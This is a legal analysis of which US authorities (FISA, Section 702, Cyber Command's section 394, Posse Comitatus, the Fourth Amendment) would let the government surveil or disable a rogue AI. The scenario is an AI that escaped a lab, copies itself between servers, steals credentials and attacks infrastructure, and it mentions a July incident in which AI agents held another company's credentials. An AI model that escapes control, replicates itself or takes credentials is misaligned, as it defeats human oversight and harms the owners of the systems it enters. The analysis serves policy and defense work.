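An AI that nobody directs fails the first test, except in the narrow cases involving terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. An AI that a foreign intelligence service launched and then lost control of may pass, because the government can name the service as its target. But it may still fail the second test, because it's doubtful that the service is still "using" the server if the AI no longer obeys it.

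The test for a physical search is easier to meet in that case. The U.S. Code allows a search of property that a foreign power owns, uses or possesses. Rental records showing that the service still held the server might therefore be enough, even if the service could no longer control the software on it. So the FBI might get an order to search the server even if the NSA could not get one to monitor it.

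In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance before a judge does, but must inform a judge of the court at the time and apply for an order as soon as practicable, within seven days at most. The government must still meet the usual standard, because the attorney general has to determine that the facts would support an ordinary order. If the court refuses the order, the surveillance must stop and the government can't use the results as evidence. It also can't share what it learned about Americans without their consent, unless the attorney general approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

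The July attack shows how awkward that deadline could be. If the attorney general had approved surveillance on July 13, on the theory that foreign spies were attacking Hugging Face, the government would have had to apply to a judge by July 20. That same day, OpenAI's staff found evidence against the theory: Hugging Face credentials among their own agents' files.

Congress added a shorter grace period in 2015 for foreigners who travel. If the NSA is lawfully watching a foreigner abroad and discovers that he has entered the United States, it may continue for up to 72 hours if a lapse in surveillance would threaten death or serious bodily harm. The rule covers a "non-United States person", so it would more clearly help the NSA follow a human operator who flew to Virginia than an AI that copied itself there in seconds.

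The attorney general can also authorize some surveillance for up to a year without a court order. That power covers communications lines used exclusively by foreign powers, and property that they openly and exclusively control. It might cover an embassy's private line, but it would not cover a rented server in a commercial data center where American customers use the same hardware.

### What happens if officials go ahead anyway

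The U.S. Code makes it a crime for an official to intentionally conduct electronic surveillance "under color of law", meaning with the apparent authority of the government, unless a statute authorizes it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, which Congress raised from five in 2024. The law provides a defense for law enforcement officers who rely on a warrant or court order, but an NSA analyst who relied on a supervisor's spoken assurance would not have that defense.

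People whom the government monitored unlawfully can also sue. An American can recover at least $10,000 or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is more, plus punitive damages and legal fees. A month of unlawful monitoring would cost at least $30,000 for each American who sued successfully, and a commercial server may hold the data of hundreds of Americans. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that the law allowing these suits does not permit them against the United States itself, which leaves individual officials as the likely defendants. Few plaintiffs are likely to win, since secret surveillance is hard to prove.

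Section 1812 is meant to prevent officials from claiming that some other law implicitly permits the surveillance. It makes FISA and the criminal surveillance statutes the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance and intercepting domestic communications, and only an express statutory authorization can add to them. Congress passed it in 2008, after the Bush administration had defended its warrantless surveillance program partly by arguing that Congress had authorized military force after September 11. A general statute on defending the country in cyberspace would not qualify because, like that authorization of force, it doesn't mention surveillance.

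According to the Congressional Research Service, Senators Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley sent a letter on June 6 urging Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to authorize surveillance that an expiring part of FISA had covered. Such an order could lawfully cover surveillance that falls outside FISA's definitions, including much of what the NSA does abroad, but inside the United States it would conflict with section 1812.

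If Congress repealed section 1812, the Fourth Amendment would still limit surveillance. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), the government had wiretapped a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan, without a warrant and without claiming that he worked for a foreign power. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant for surveillance of a domestic threat. It did not decide whether the same rule applies to foreign powers and their agents, and the court that hears FISA appeals has since accepted an exception to the warrant requirement for foreign intelligence. An AI that escaped from an American laboratory and serves nobody looks much more like a domestic threat than a foreign one.

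### Section 702 and its lapse

Section 702 allowed the NSA to collect more with less paperwork than any other part of FISA. The surveillance court approved the program's general rules once a year, and the agencies then picked their own foreign targets without a separate order for each. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies identify each target by something like an e-mail address or phone number, and American providers must then hand over the target's communications.

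The NSA can't use the program to target an AI that it knows is running in the United States. A target must be a non-US person whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. Section 702 also bars the agency from targeting a foreigner as a pretext for watching someone in the United States, and from intentionally collecting messages when it knows that the sender and every recipient are in the country. The NSA therefore can't use the program to collect traffic between copies of the AI in Virginia and Oregon.

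If people abroad are running the AI, however, Section 702 could be the NSA's best source. The agency could collect the operators' e-mails about the AI, the receipts for the servers they rented and the commands they sent to Virginia, because one party to each exchange is a foreigner overseas. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to cooperate to more companies with access to the equipment that stores or carries communications, which makes it easier to reach data centers. Officials have long credited the program with helping to stop ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *FISA* (Grayer, 2026). The court's current approval is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it would cover every foreign hacking group.

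Searching this material for the Denver company's name raises a separate Fourth Amendment problem. According to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that such a search is a distinct event under the amendment, and a judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant. The rulings concerned the FBI, but a company could make the same argument against the NSA. If the company is the AI's victim, the simplest solution is to ask for its consent.

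Congress let Section 702, the statute underlying this analysis, expire on June 12, 2026, along with the rest of Title VII of FISA. The section had been due to expire on April 20, but Congress extended it to April 30, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported, and then to June 12. The House voted 235 to 191 on April 29 to renew it until 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 on June 5 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

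Collection continues because the repeal left existing court approvals in force until they expire. In March, the surveillance court approved the program for a year, so the NSA can keep using it until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director have asked Congress to act before the new Democratic majority takes over in January, because they expect it to add stronger warrant requirements. By December 4, Congress had not renewed the law.

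Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, though he worried that companies might begin to refuse to cooperate. If a provider refused, the surveillance court could order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it disobeyed.

The larger change will come on March 17 if Congress does nothing by then. The government would generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications it wanted to collect inside the United States, and each order would require probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. A foreign intelligence service running an AI would still qualify. An ordinary criminal gang abroad usually would not, so the NSA could lose access to the gang's accounts with American providers but could still monitor the gang overseas.

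The repeal also removed the provisions that required a court order to target Americans abroad. If the Denver company's AI copied itself to the company's own servers in Frankfurt, the company's main safeguard there might now be the attorney general's approval under section 2.5, which would still require probable cause that the company was a foreign power or its agent.

Congress could write a rule for rogue AI. In 2024 it expanded FISA's definition of "foreign intelligence information" to cover the international trade in drugs that drive overdose deaths, without requiring any link to a foreign government, as the CustomsMobile copy of the code shows. It has added nothing comparable for AI.

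### An AI that nobody directs

If the Denver company cooperates and the NSA has a proper purpose, the agency could obtain nearly everything on the server. The company could give the NSA a complete copy of the server, which might include the model's weights, its original instructions, the passwords it had stolen and a list of the other computers it had contacted. The cloud provider could add its network records with the company's consent. The NSA could also watch the AI's traffic as it reached the company's server. Its analysts might learn from this how the AI got in and whether a person had been giving it orders.

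The NSA would still lose track of the AI whenever the AI moved to someone else's server. The agents in the July attack used accounts at several companies, and the NSA would have needed a new agreement from each owner whose private data it wanted to see. It would also have to keep showing that the work fell within its authority. It should leave the evidence to the FBI unless the case involved a threat to national security systems, a foreign connection, or an imminent danger to life that bore on one of the NSA's functions. The FBI can ask for NSA experts through a separate process.

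If nobody consents, the NSA can read whatever is public, including security notices and any stolen data the AI has posted online. It may also be able to buy some information. Mother Jones reports that the government may still lawfully buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, acknowledged in a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency bought records of internet traffic, including traffic that stayed entirely within the United States. Such records show which machines communicated but not what they sent. They could reveal that the Denver server had begun contacting hundreds of unfamiliar machines. The NSA would again need an authorized purpose for using them.

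The NSA could also search the foreign intelligence it already holds for signs that a foreign government knew about the AI or was trying to capture it. If lives were in danger, the cloud provider could volunteer the relevant communications even if the customer objected. But the NSA could not lawfully break into the server to read its files or tap its private traffic, because the surveillance court has no basis for an order against an AI that serves no foreign power. The FBI could still ask an ordinary federal judge for a search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the server holds evidence of a crime but does not require any link to a foreign power.

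## Whether Cyber Command may disable the AI on its own authority

A Cyber Command team might be able to stop the AI by deleting its files or crashing the Denver company's server. This would raise far fewer legal problems if the company invited the team in. If the company refused or couldn't be reached, General Rudd's staff would need a law that lets the military disable a private computer inside the United States to go ahead, and they would look first in Title 10.

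### The command's mission

The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (section 167b) established Cyber Command. It gives the command a "principal mission" of directing and coordinating military cyber operations to "defend and advance national interests" with "domestic and international partners".

That wording could cover a rogue AI in Virginia, but neither it nor the command's assigned missions supply the legal authority to act. Most of section 167b concerns budgets, training, promotions and reporting lines. One clause gives the commander authority to conduct "all affairs of such Command relating to cyber operations activities", but it appears among duties such as writing doctrine and certifying training, and it puts him in charge only of his own organization. Until 2021 the statute described the command's main function as preparing forces "to carry out assigned missions",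 and nothing in the newer wording appears to let the command assign missions to itself.

### What section 394 covers

Section 394 is more promising because it concerns operations. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* requires the secretary of defense to prepare the armed forces for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them "to defend the United States and its allies". It gives the example of responding to malicious cyber activity by a "foreign power", as FISA defines the term.

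The section Congress passed in 2015 covered only responses to a foreign power. In 2018 Congress added the general purpose of defending the country and put "including" before the reference to foreign powers, which made responding to them one example of that purpose.

Robert Chesney explains in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020) that the Defense Department had struggled to get secret cyber operations approved because other agencies suspected that they were covert actions. Congress settled the dispute by labeling these operations traditional military activities.

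Section 394 also contains a rule of construction that bars reading the section as authorizing "specific military activities or operations". The section describes a kind of work that the military should be ready to do, and each operation still needs an order and a legal basis from outside the section.

### Three laws about foreign attackers

Congress has supplied that legal basis for some targets. Three provisions, all in the notes to section 394, cover particular attackers.

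| Provision | Who decides | Target | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1642 of the fiscal 2019 defense act | The president and the defense secretary, or their alternates | Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, during an active campaign of cyberattacks on the government or people of the United States | "Foreign cyberspace" |
| Section 1511 of the fiscal 2023 defense act | The president | Any foreign power, during such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure | "Foreign cyberspace" |
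| Section 1505 of the fiscal 2024 defense act | The defense secretary, in support of other agencies | Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle, traffic or commit other crimes across the southern border | "Cyberspace" |

If Chinese intelligence were running the AI in Virginia as part of a long campaign against the United States, Section 1642 would let Cyber Command attack the Chinese service's own machines in China, but the Denver company's server would still be in Virginia. Congress did not define "foreign cyberspace", so a lawyer could argue that a server becomes foreign once a foreign state controls it. But that theory would also make every American laptop with Chinese malware on it part of foreign cyberspace, which Congress is unlikely to have meant.

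If nobody directs the AI, no foreign power is involved, so neither section 1642 nor section 1511 applies. Section 1505 doesn't mention foreign cyberspace, but it covers only Mexican organizations, and the secretary is to consult Mexico's government where appropriate. Section 1505 shows that Congress can authorize cyber operations against a target other than a state, and that Congress named the target when it did so.

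These provisions don't forbid any operation in Virginia. Chesney calls section 1642 a "belt-and-suspenders" measure, meaning that Congress wanted to remove doubt about one group of operations without declaring all others illegal. Section 1642 also preserves any other authority the secretary has. The lawyer still has to consider section 394 and the president's constitutional powers, which raise separate questions in an emergency.

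### Who approves an operation, and who hears about it

General Rudd couldn't order a clandestine operation on his own authority, because section 394 defines one as an operation that the president or the secretary of defense has authorized. How the president and the secretary divide these decisions is mostly secret.

One older set of rules, Presidential Policy Directive 20, is public because Edward Snowden leaked it and the Guardian published it in 2013. President Obama had signed it the year before. Except in emergencies, it required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have effects inside the United States. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that the memorandum lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive operations.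 CyberScoop reported in November 2022 that President Biden was about to leave most of that delegation in place. It is not public whether the old rule on domestic effects survived these changes.

The answer would matter less than it seems, because a delegation only changes who signs the order. The president can delegate only powers the president already has, so delegating to the secretary would not give either of them power over private servers.

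The fiscal 2020 defense act requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional armed services committees within 15 days of receiving one of these delegations of authority, and again within 15 days of approving a plan under it. The second notice must list the countries where the military may act, a requirement that fits an operation abroad better than one inside the United States.

Section 395 adds a faster rule for "sensitive" operations, which the secretary must report to the defense committees in writing within 48 hours. The rule covers only operations against a foreign terrorist organization or a country, including its proxy forces. The operation must also carry some notable risk, such as collateral damage or political retaliation, unless the secretary decides that it deserves notice anyway. An attack on an undirected AI in Virginia would be the most legally doubtful operation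 the command could run, but the 48-hour rule might not apply because the attack would have neither kind of target.

The committees would probably still find out. Section 394 entitles them to a quarterly briefing on military cyber operations. Section 396 separately requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses as a weapon a cyber capability it has approved for that use under international law. That rule has no geographic limit. These reporting requirements don't authorize an operation, and section 395 expressly disclaims any new authority.

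### Why a covert action finding would not help

If Title 10 falls short, a presidential finding that treats the shutdown as a covert action would not supply the missing authority. As Chesney explains, the covert action statute, section 3093 of Title 50, covers only operations meant to have an effect overseas. The statute applies to every part of the government.

The Virginia operation fails that test because its target and its immediate effect are both in the United States. An official could argue that disabling the AI would change conditions abroad because it is attacking hospitals in France. That argument might bring the operation within the definition, but under section 3093 a finding still can't authorize a violation of the Constitution or any federal statute, including the laws against hacking.

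The job would also probably go to the CIA, because Executive Order 12333 gives it covert action in peacetime unless the president determines that another agency is more likely to succeed. And a finding lets the government deny its role in something it is otherwise allowed to do, whereas General Rudd's staff don't need deniability and are still looking for legal authority to act.

### The argument for acting in Virginia

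A lawyer who wanted to approve the operation would first point out that Congress limited sections 1642 and 1511 to "foreign" cyberspace but left that limit out of section 394. Congress evidently knew how to confine operations to foreign networks and chose not to do so in the general statute. The lawyer would also argue that defending the United States is a broad enough purpose to cover action against an AI that is switching off power stations, whoever built it. Since 2018, the statute has listed a foreign power as only one example of an attacker. Section 394 also affirms operations in "areas in which hostilities are not occurring", which would include Virginia.

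Cyber Command has a stronger argument for acting on its own authority if the AI attacks the military's networks. It defends those networks every day, at home and abroad, and doesn't need a foreign nexus to do so. The Defense Department also rents space from commercial cloud companies, so a military customer and the Denver company could be using the same provider's data center in Virginia. If the AI broke into the military's space, Cyber Command could delete it from there because the system would belong to the military, just as OpenAI could delete its agents' accounts from its own system in July.

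But the AI might keep attacking from the Denver company's server. Disabling it there would be what the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 manual on cyberspace operations calls a "response action", a defensive operation outside the network under attack, without the permission of the affected system's owner. Section 394's definition of clandestine operations includes defending against malicious activity aimed at Defense Department networks, and this part of the definition doesn't require the attacker to be foreign. If the AI was corrupting missile warning data and the provider couldn't cut it off, the government's case would be about as strong as it could be.

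### Why the argument probably fails

According to the same manual, response actions normally take place in foreign cyberspace, and the history of section 394 supports that view. Chesney reports that the members of Congress who wrote the final 2018 text complained that the military could act secretly in the air, at sea, on the ground and in space but not in cyberspace. They wanted cyber operations to have the same freedom, but the military has no tradition of secretly raiding office buildings in the United States.

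The phrase "when appropriately authorized" in section 394 implies that the authorization comes from outside the section. Congress confirmed this in the rule of construction, so a lawyer can't rely on section 394 alone for that authorization.

Judges would also expect clearer authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court wrote in 2001 that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it doesn't make fundamental changes through vague or minor provisions. A general power for the armed forces to break into civilian computers in the United States would be a fundamental change, particularly when Congress has made it a crime to use those forces to execute the laws without express permission.

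If Chesney is right that Congress was removing doubt, sections 1642 and 1511 may authorize some operations that section 394 already covered. These narrower laws are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that section 394 does not cover everything that defends the country.

Even so, section 394 probably doesn't let Cyber Command disable the Denver company's server. No court appears to have decided the question. The government's case would be stronger if the AI were attacking military networks, but the command could usually protect itself by blocking the server's traffic at the edge of its own network and asking the provider to disable the server. The government would have to explain why those steps weren't enough.

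### Disabling a private machine under the Constitution

The Denver company would still have constitutional rights in its property even if Congress plainly authorized the operation. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court defined a seizure of property as a "meaningful interference" with someone's possession of it. Crashing the company's server or deleting its files would meet that test, even if the team never read the files.

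The company wouldn't have to show that anything on the server was private. In *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), sheriff's deputies stood by while a landlord's workers towed away a family's mobile home. The Supreme Court treated the removal as a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, although nobody had searched the home and the dispute was about an eviction.

The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable seizures, and an emergency can make a seizure without a warrant reasonable. Firefighters, for example, may enter a burning building without a warrant, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978). An AI shutting down ventilators would create a similar emergency, but one copying passwords probably wouldn't, at least if there was time to ask a judge for a warrant.

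How the team stops the AI also matters. In *Jacobsen*, federal agents destroyed a trace of white powder to test it for cocaine, and the Court accepted this partly because the loss was so small. Pausing the machine and keeping a full copy of its contents would be much easier to defend than wiping it. If the AI installed itself without permission, the company has no obvious interest in keeping the AI, so deleting only the AI would do the company little harm. But the AI may have altered programs the company needs or stored its own files among the company's, and a team working in a hurry might not be able to separate the AI's files and changes from the company's own data.

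The Fifth Amendment adds a right to due process, which usually means notice and a hearing before the government destroys someone's property. Courts make exceptions for urgent dangers under the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies the same requirement to states. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago skip the hearing before destroying food that its inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterward. The right to sue afterward helps little if the operation is secret, because a company that thinks its server simply failed won't know it has anyone to sue.

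The government must also pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, though not for every loss it causes. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court refused to compensate oil companies for terminals in Manila that the Army had demolished in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Government lawyers would cite the case, and the Denver company could answer that its property was not in the path of an invading army. Even if the government owed compensation, it could pay after the operation, and the debt wouldn't make the operation unlawful.

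All of this applies to each party whose property the team damages. If other businesses store files with the Denver company, each may have its own claim, even if the Denver company gave the team permission.

### Whether the hacking law exempts Cyber Command

Breaking into the server would also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act unless the owner permitted it or an exemption applied. The likely exemption is section 1030(f) of Title 18. According to ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational*, it protects "lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity" by a law enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency.

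Cyber Command is neither a law enforcement agency nor an intelligence agency. It is a military command, and Congress's statutory list of the intelligence community includes the NSA but not Cyber Command. General Rudd runs both, but giving the job to the NSA wouldn't help, because the NSA has no authority of its own to disable a domestic server. Section 1030(f) removes the criminal penalty only for activity that is already lawful, and it doesn't grant any authority to act.

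Because the exemption leaves out the military, the hacking law would seem to prohibit some of Cyber Command's ordinary work. The law covers many computers abroad, and Cyber Command breaks into foreign computers as part of its job. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, it disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company known for spreading propaganda to American voters. Congress continued to support such operations, and nobody prosecuted the people who carried this one out.

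The best explanation is the public authority justification, an old principle of criminal law under which a general prohibition doesn't apply to officials properly carrying out their duties. The Justice Department relied on it in a 2010 opinion about killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen who had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen. The Department concluded that a statute against killing Americans abroad did not cover a lawful military operation.

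Section 1642 or a valid presidential order can supply the public authority for an attack on a Russian server. For the server in Virginia, a government lawyer must first show that Cyber Command has a lawful power to disable it, and section 394 doesn't settle whether it does. Service members who followed the attorney general's advice seem unlikely to be prosecuted, but a government lawyer shouldn't tell them that section 1030(f) protects them.

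### The August 2026 memorandum

The administration's newest program for attacking criminals' computers appears to follow the exemption closely. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that would let vetted private companies spy on foreign cybercriminals and disrupt their systems on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes the work as part of investigatory, protective or intelligence operations "carried out by Federal law enforcement". ComplexDiscovery thought the drafters had section 1030(f) in mind, and noted that no court had tested whether that section protects contractors.

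Two executive directors run the program, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must coordinate with each other and approve each operation in writing before a company acts. They can't approve anything likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

The published text gives Cyber Command no operating role. It mentions the Defense Department mainly as one of several departments that the program must consult to avoid conflicting operations, although a classified annex may add to that role. The administration put law enforcement agencies in charge of disrupting criminals who don't work for a government. That choice is consistent with its lawyers doubting the military's authority, but doesn't prove that they did.

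The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes the program's targets as criminal organizations that attack Americans from foreign jurisdictions. Under the memorandum, a target must be a foreign group that is not part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one, and officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence connects it to a state. A Romanian gang that launched an AI would qualify, but an AI that escaped from an American laboratory and acts for nobody would not, because no foreign group is behind it.

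A company that discovers it has unintentionally targeted a computer in the United States must stop immediately and report the mistake, and the report then goes to the Justice Department. The same rule protects US persons and any computer they control, wherever it is. To target an American company's server deliberately, officials would first have to obtain any judicial or other authorization the law required. So the program might let a contractor attack the Romanian gang's own machines but not the server in Virginia that runs the gang's AI.

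It's also unclear how soon anyone could use the program. Its operating procedures were due around October 11, but ComplexDiscovery noted that the government has no duty to publish them. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the companies would carry out the attacks or only prepare them for federal employees.

### Copies on foreign servers

Cyber Command is more used to operating abroad, and the AI could copy itself to a foreign server, such as one in Frankfurt. If one of the four countries in section 1642 is using the AI in a sustained campaign, the president and the secretary can authorize the command to act against it there. Section 1511 allows the same response when any other foreign power is attacking the government or critical infrastructure. A foreigner who owned the Frankfurt server would have a weak Fourth Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez*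 (1990) that the amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from an American search.

If no state is behind the copy, neither of those provisions applies. Chesney also lists the 2001 law authorizing force after the September 11 attacks as a basis for some cyber operations, and Cyber Command's campaign against the Islamic State drew on it. But an escaped AI has no connection to those attacks, so the government would have to rely on section 394's general language and on the president's power as commander in chief.

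That combination is much stronger for a server in Frankfurt than for one in Virginia. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, has long argued that a president needs Congress's approval only for operations large enough to be "war". According to Chesney, the office looks mainly at whether an operation exposes American troops to serious danger over a substantial period. It concluded that air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 fell short of war. Deleting a program from a rented server in Germany would be a much smaller operation than either.

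However, the executive branch devised this test itself, and critics dispute it. Chesney warns that it relies on an increasingly dated picture of military power, because it gives little weight to attacks that don't endanger Americans. The test also covers only whether the president needs congressional approval. Germany might regard an operation on its territory without its consent as a violation of its sovereignty, and asking the German government or the cloud provider to shut down the server could make the operation unnecessary.

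Some of the problems with acting in Virginia can also arise overseas. If the Frankfurt server belongs to the Denver company, the owner is still a US person with constitutional rights, though courts have been less willing to require warrants for searches abroad. Cloud customers also often keep synchronized copies of their data in several places, so deleting files in Frankfurt may also delete them in Virginia.

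Here too, it is uncertain whether the secretary must notify Congress. Section 395 covers an operation against a "country", and an operation against an AI that is only located in Germany may not qualify. The secretary could avoid the question by notifying Congress anyway.

### The 2026 and 2027 defense bills

Congress usually changes Cyber Command's powers through the annual defense authorization act. The fiscal 2026 act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, added a new subsection to section 167b. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the relevant provision requires the commander to set up processes for planning and budgeting.

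Another provision of the act prevents the Pentagon from using its funds to "reduce or diminish" the commander's responsibilities and authorities. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* reports that this effectively preserves the dual hat. The provision protects General Rudd's existing powers but does not add to them. None of the provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes lets Cyber Command operate on private computers in the United States.

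The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense policy bill on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. The House bill would set up a program for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department's own systems. A summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee describes a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks. Neither change would give the military power over a server in Virginia. A summary can easily omit an amendment to section 394, though, so the lawyer would need to read the final text.

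Representative Andy Ogles has proposed an amendment to the 2027 bill that addresses the domestic gap. Its draft findings describe Cyber Command as focused on warfighting and "not structured or resourced" for domestic defense or law enforcement. They present the Coast Guard as the model for protecting civilian systems because it is an armed service that can enforce the law and sits in a civilian department in peacetime. The draft findings have no legal force, and they concern Cyber Command's organization more than its legal powers.

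## Whether disabling the AI would be military law enforcement

Even if General Rudd's lawyers found a legal basis for the operation, perhaps in an order from the president, they would still have to deal with the Posse Comitatus Act. The Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law inside the United States unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Courts have applied the Act to soldiers at roadblocks, and they have applied a companion rule to a Navy investigator who searched home computers. No court appears to have applied either one to shutting down software.

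### The 1878 law and its companion

A *posse comitatus*, Latin for "the power of the county", was a group of residents whom a sheriff could summon to help keep order. After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South and enforced federal law, including the voting rights of formerly enslaved people. During the 1876 presidential election, soldiers stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). Rutherford Hayes, a Republican, won narrowly after disputed results in those three states, and Southern Democrats set out to remove the troops. Representative William Kimmel of Maryland introduced the bill in May 1878, warning that a president could use the army to "substitute his will for law".

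Nunn (2024), in *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement*, says more bluntly that Congress wanted to keep the army from interfering while southern states established Jim Crow, their system of racial segregation. Nunn still thinks the principle is sound and wants Congress to strengthen the Act.

The Act now applies to anyone who "willfully uses any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The 1878 version named only the Army, and Congress added the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in 2021. The Act doesn't cover the Coast Guard, which has its own law enforcement powers, or National Guard troops under a governor's command. It does cover Cyber Command's service members, because they come from the named services.

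In 1981 Congress added the companion rule, now section 275 of Title 10. It requires the secretary of defense to issue regulations that bar service members from "direct participation" in "a search, seizure, arrest, or other similar activity" unless another law authorizes it. Breaking those regulations is not a crime under section 275. Other sections of the same chapter let the military share information with police, lend them equipment and give them expert advice. A Cyber Command team may therefore help civilian officers in these ways, as long as it leaves searches, seizures, arrests and similar activities to them.

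### Three tests and three acts

Courts have used three tests to decide whether the military enforced the law or only helped civilians enforce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*. The tests are whether civilian officers made "direct active use" of military personnel, whether the military's role pervaded the civilians' work, and whether the military subjected people to power that was regulatory, proscriptive or compulsory. Regulatory power directs people, proscriptive power (some opinions use "prescriptive" instead) forbids them to do something, and compulsory power forces them to do something. A "yes" on any one test is enough to break the rules.

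The table applies the tests to three things a Cyber Command team might do about the AI on the Denver company's server.

| What the team does | Direct active use | Pervading civilian work | Regulatory, proscriptive or compulsory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses logs that the company has handed over | Probably not, if the team only explains an attack; yes, if it investigates a crime for the FBI | Only if its findings become the core of the FBI's case | No, because nobody has to do anything |
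| Advises FBI operators | Probably not, while the agents make the decisions | Possibly, if the agents merely follow the team's instructions | No |
| Types the command that stops the machine | Yes, if it does so for the FBI | Possibly, since this is the decisive step | Yes, if the company has not agreed |

The source of the logs matters. The Defense Department's 2013 regulations forbid its personnel to collect evidence for civilian police. They also forbid forensic work on evidence "obtained from a suspect" for a civilian case in the United States, unless the case has a connection to the department. The Denver company is a victim, so its logs don't count as evidence obtained from a suspect, though logs the FBI had seized from a developer it suspected of a crime would.

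Courts have disagreed about whether the Act permits military advice to law enforcement, even in cases about the same event. The tests grew out of trials that followed the 1973 occupation of Wounded Knee, South Dakota, by Native American activists, during which Army officers advised the FBI and federal marshals. One federal judge acquitted several defendants of obstructing law enforcement officers because the Army's involvement left a reasonable doubt that those officers had been acting lawfully. Another judge treated military advice on tactics as passive help that the Act permits. The second view fits better with section 273 of Title 10, which now expressly allows expert advice, but an adviser who starts giving orders loses that protection.

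The operation is much easier to defend if an FBI agent, rather than someone in the military, runs a tool that Cyber Command wrote, because the military has then supplied equipment and the agent has carried out the operation. This defense is weaker if the agent presses one key to start a program that only the military team understands.

The government could also argue that a single command is too minor to violate the Act. In *Newsom v. Trump*, the court found that Marines who detained a veteran at a federal building had not violated the Act, because the incident was isolated and they quickly handed him to civilian officers. But shutting down the Denver company's server would be the whole purpose of the operation, and it would leave nothing for civilian officers to take over.

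### A Navy investigator and the computers of Washington State

The closest digital precedent comes from an investigation that began in 2010 in Brunswick, Georgia. Steve Logan, a civilian special agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), and two colleagues started looking for people who shared child pornography online, using RoundUp, a program built for a police task force. RoundUp searches file-sharing networks, where users open a folder on their computers to everyone else, for the hash values of known illegal images. A hash value is a code that identifies a file and stays the same unless someone changes the file.

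In 2011 NCIS agents in Washington State asked Logan to search there. RoundUp could limit a search to a place but not to members of the military, so he searched the whole state. He found a computer that had shared several illegal files and downloaded two images and a video from it. To learn the owner's name, he requested a subpoena, writing that the area's heavy military presence made a military suspect likely. The internet provider, Comcast, identified Michael Dreyer of Algona.

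A background check showed that Dreyer had no current military connection. Logan wrote up his findings anyway and sent them to NCIS in Washington, which gave them to the local police. Police officers and later a federal agent obtained warrants and found 21 videos and more than 1,300 images. A federal jury convicted Dreyer, and the judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

Dreyer argued that the Navy had no right to investigate him. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Dreyer* (2014), all three judges agreed that Logan had broken the rules, and two held that the trial court should have excluded the evidence. Just Security called this apparently the first such ruling by any federal court. A larger Ninth Circuit panel then reheard the case, and in *United States v. Michael Dreyer* (2015) the majority again found a violation but did not exclude the evidence.

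The majority held that Logan's work had pervaded the civilian case, because his report was the basis for the first warrant. It found a violation of the regulations issued under section 275 (then numbered 375) rather than of the criminal Act, which didn't yet name the Navy. Logan was a civilian and never left Georgia, but neither fact helped the government, because NCIS answers to the Navy and the court considered whose authority he was using. The NSA is in a similar position, because the 2013 regulations also bind the Defense Department's civilian employees.

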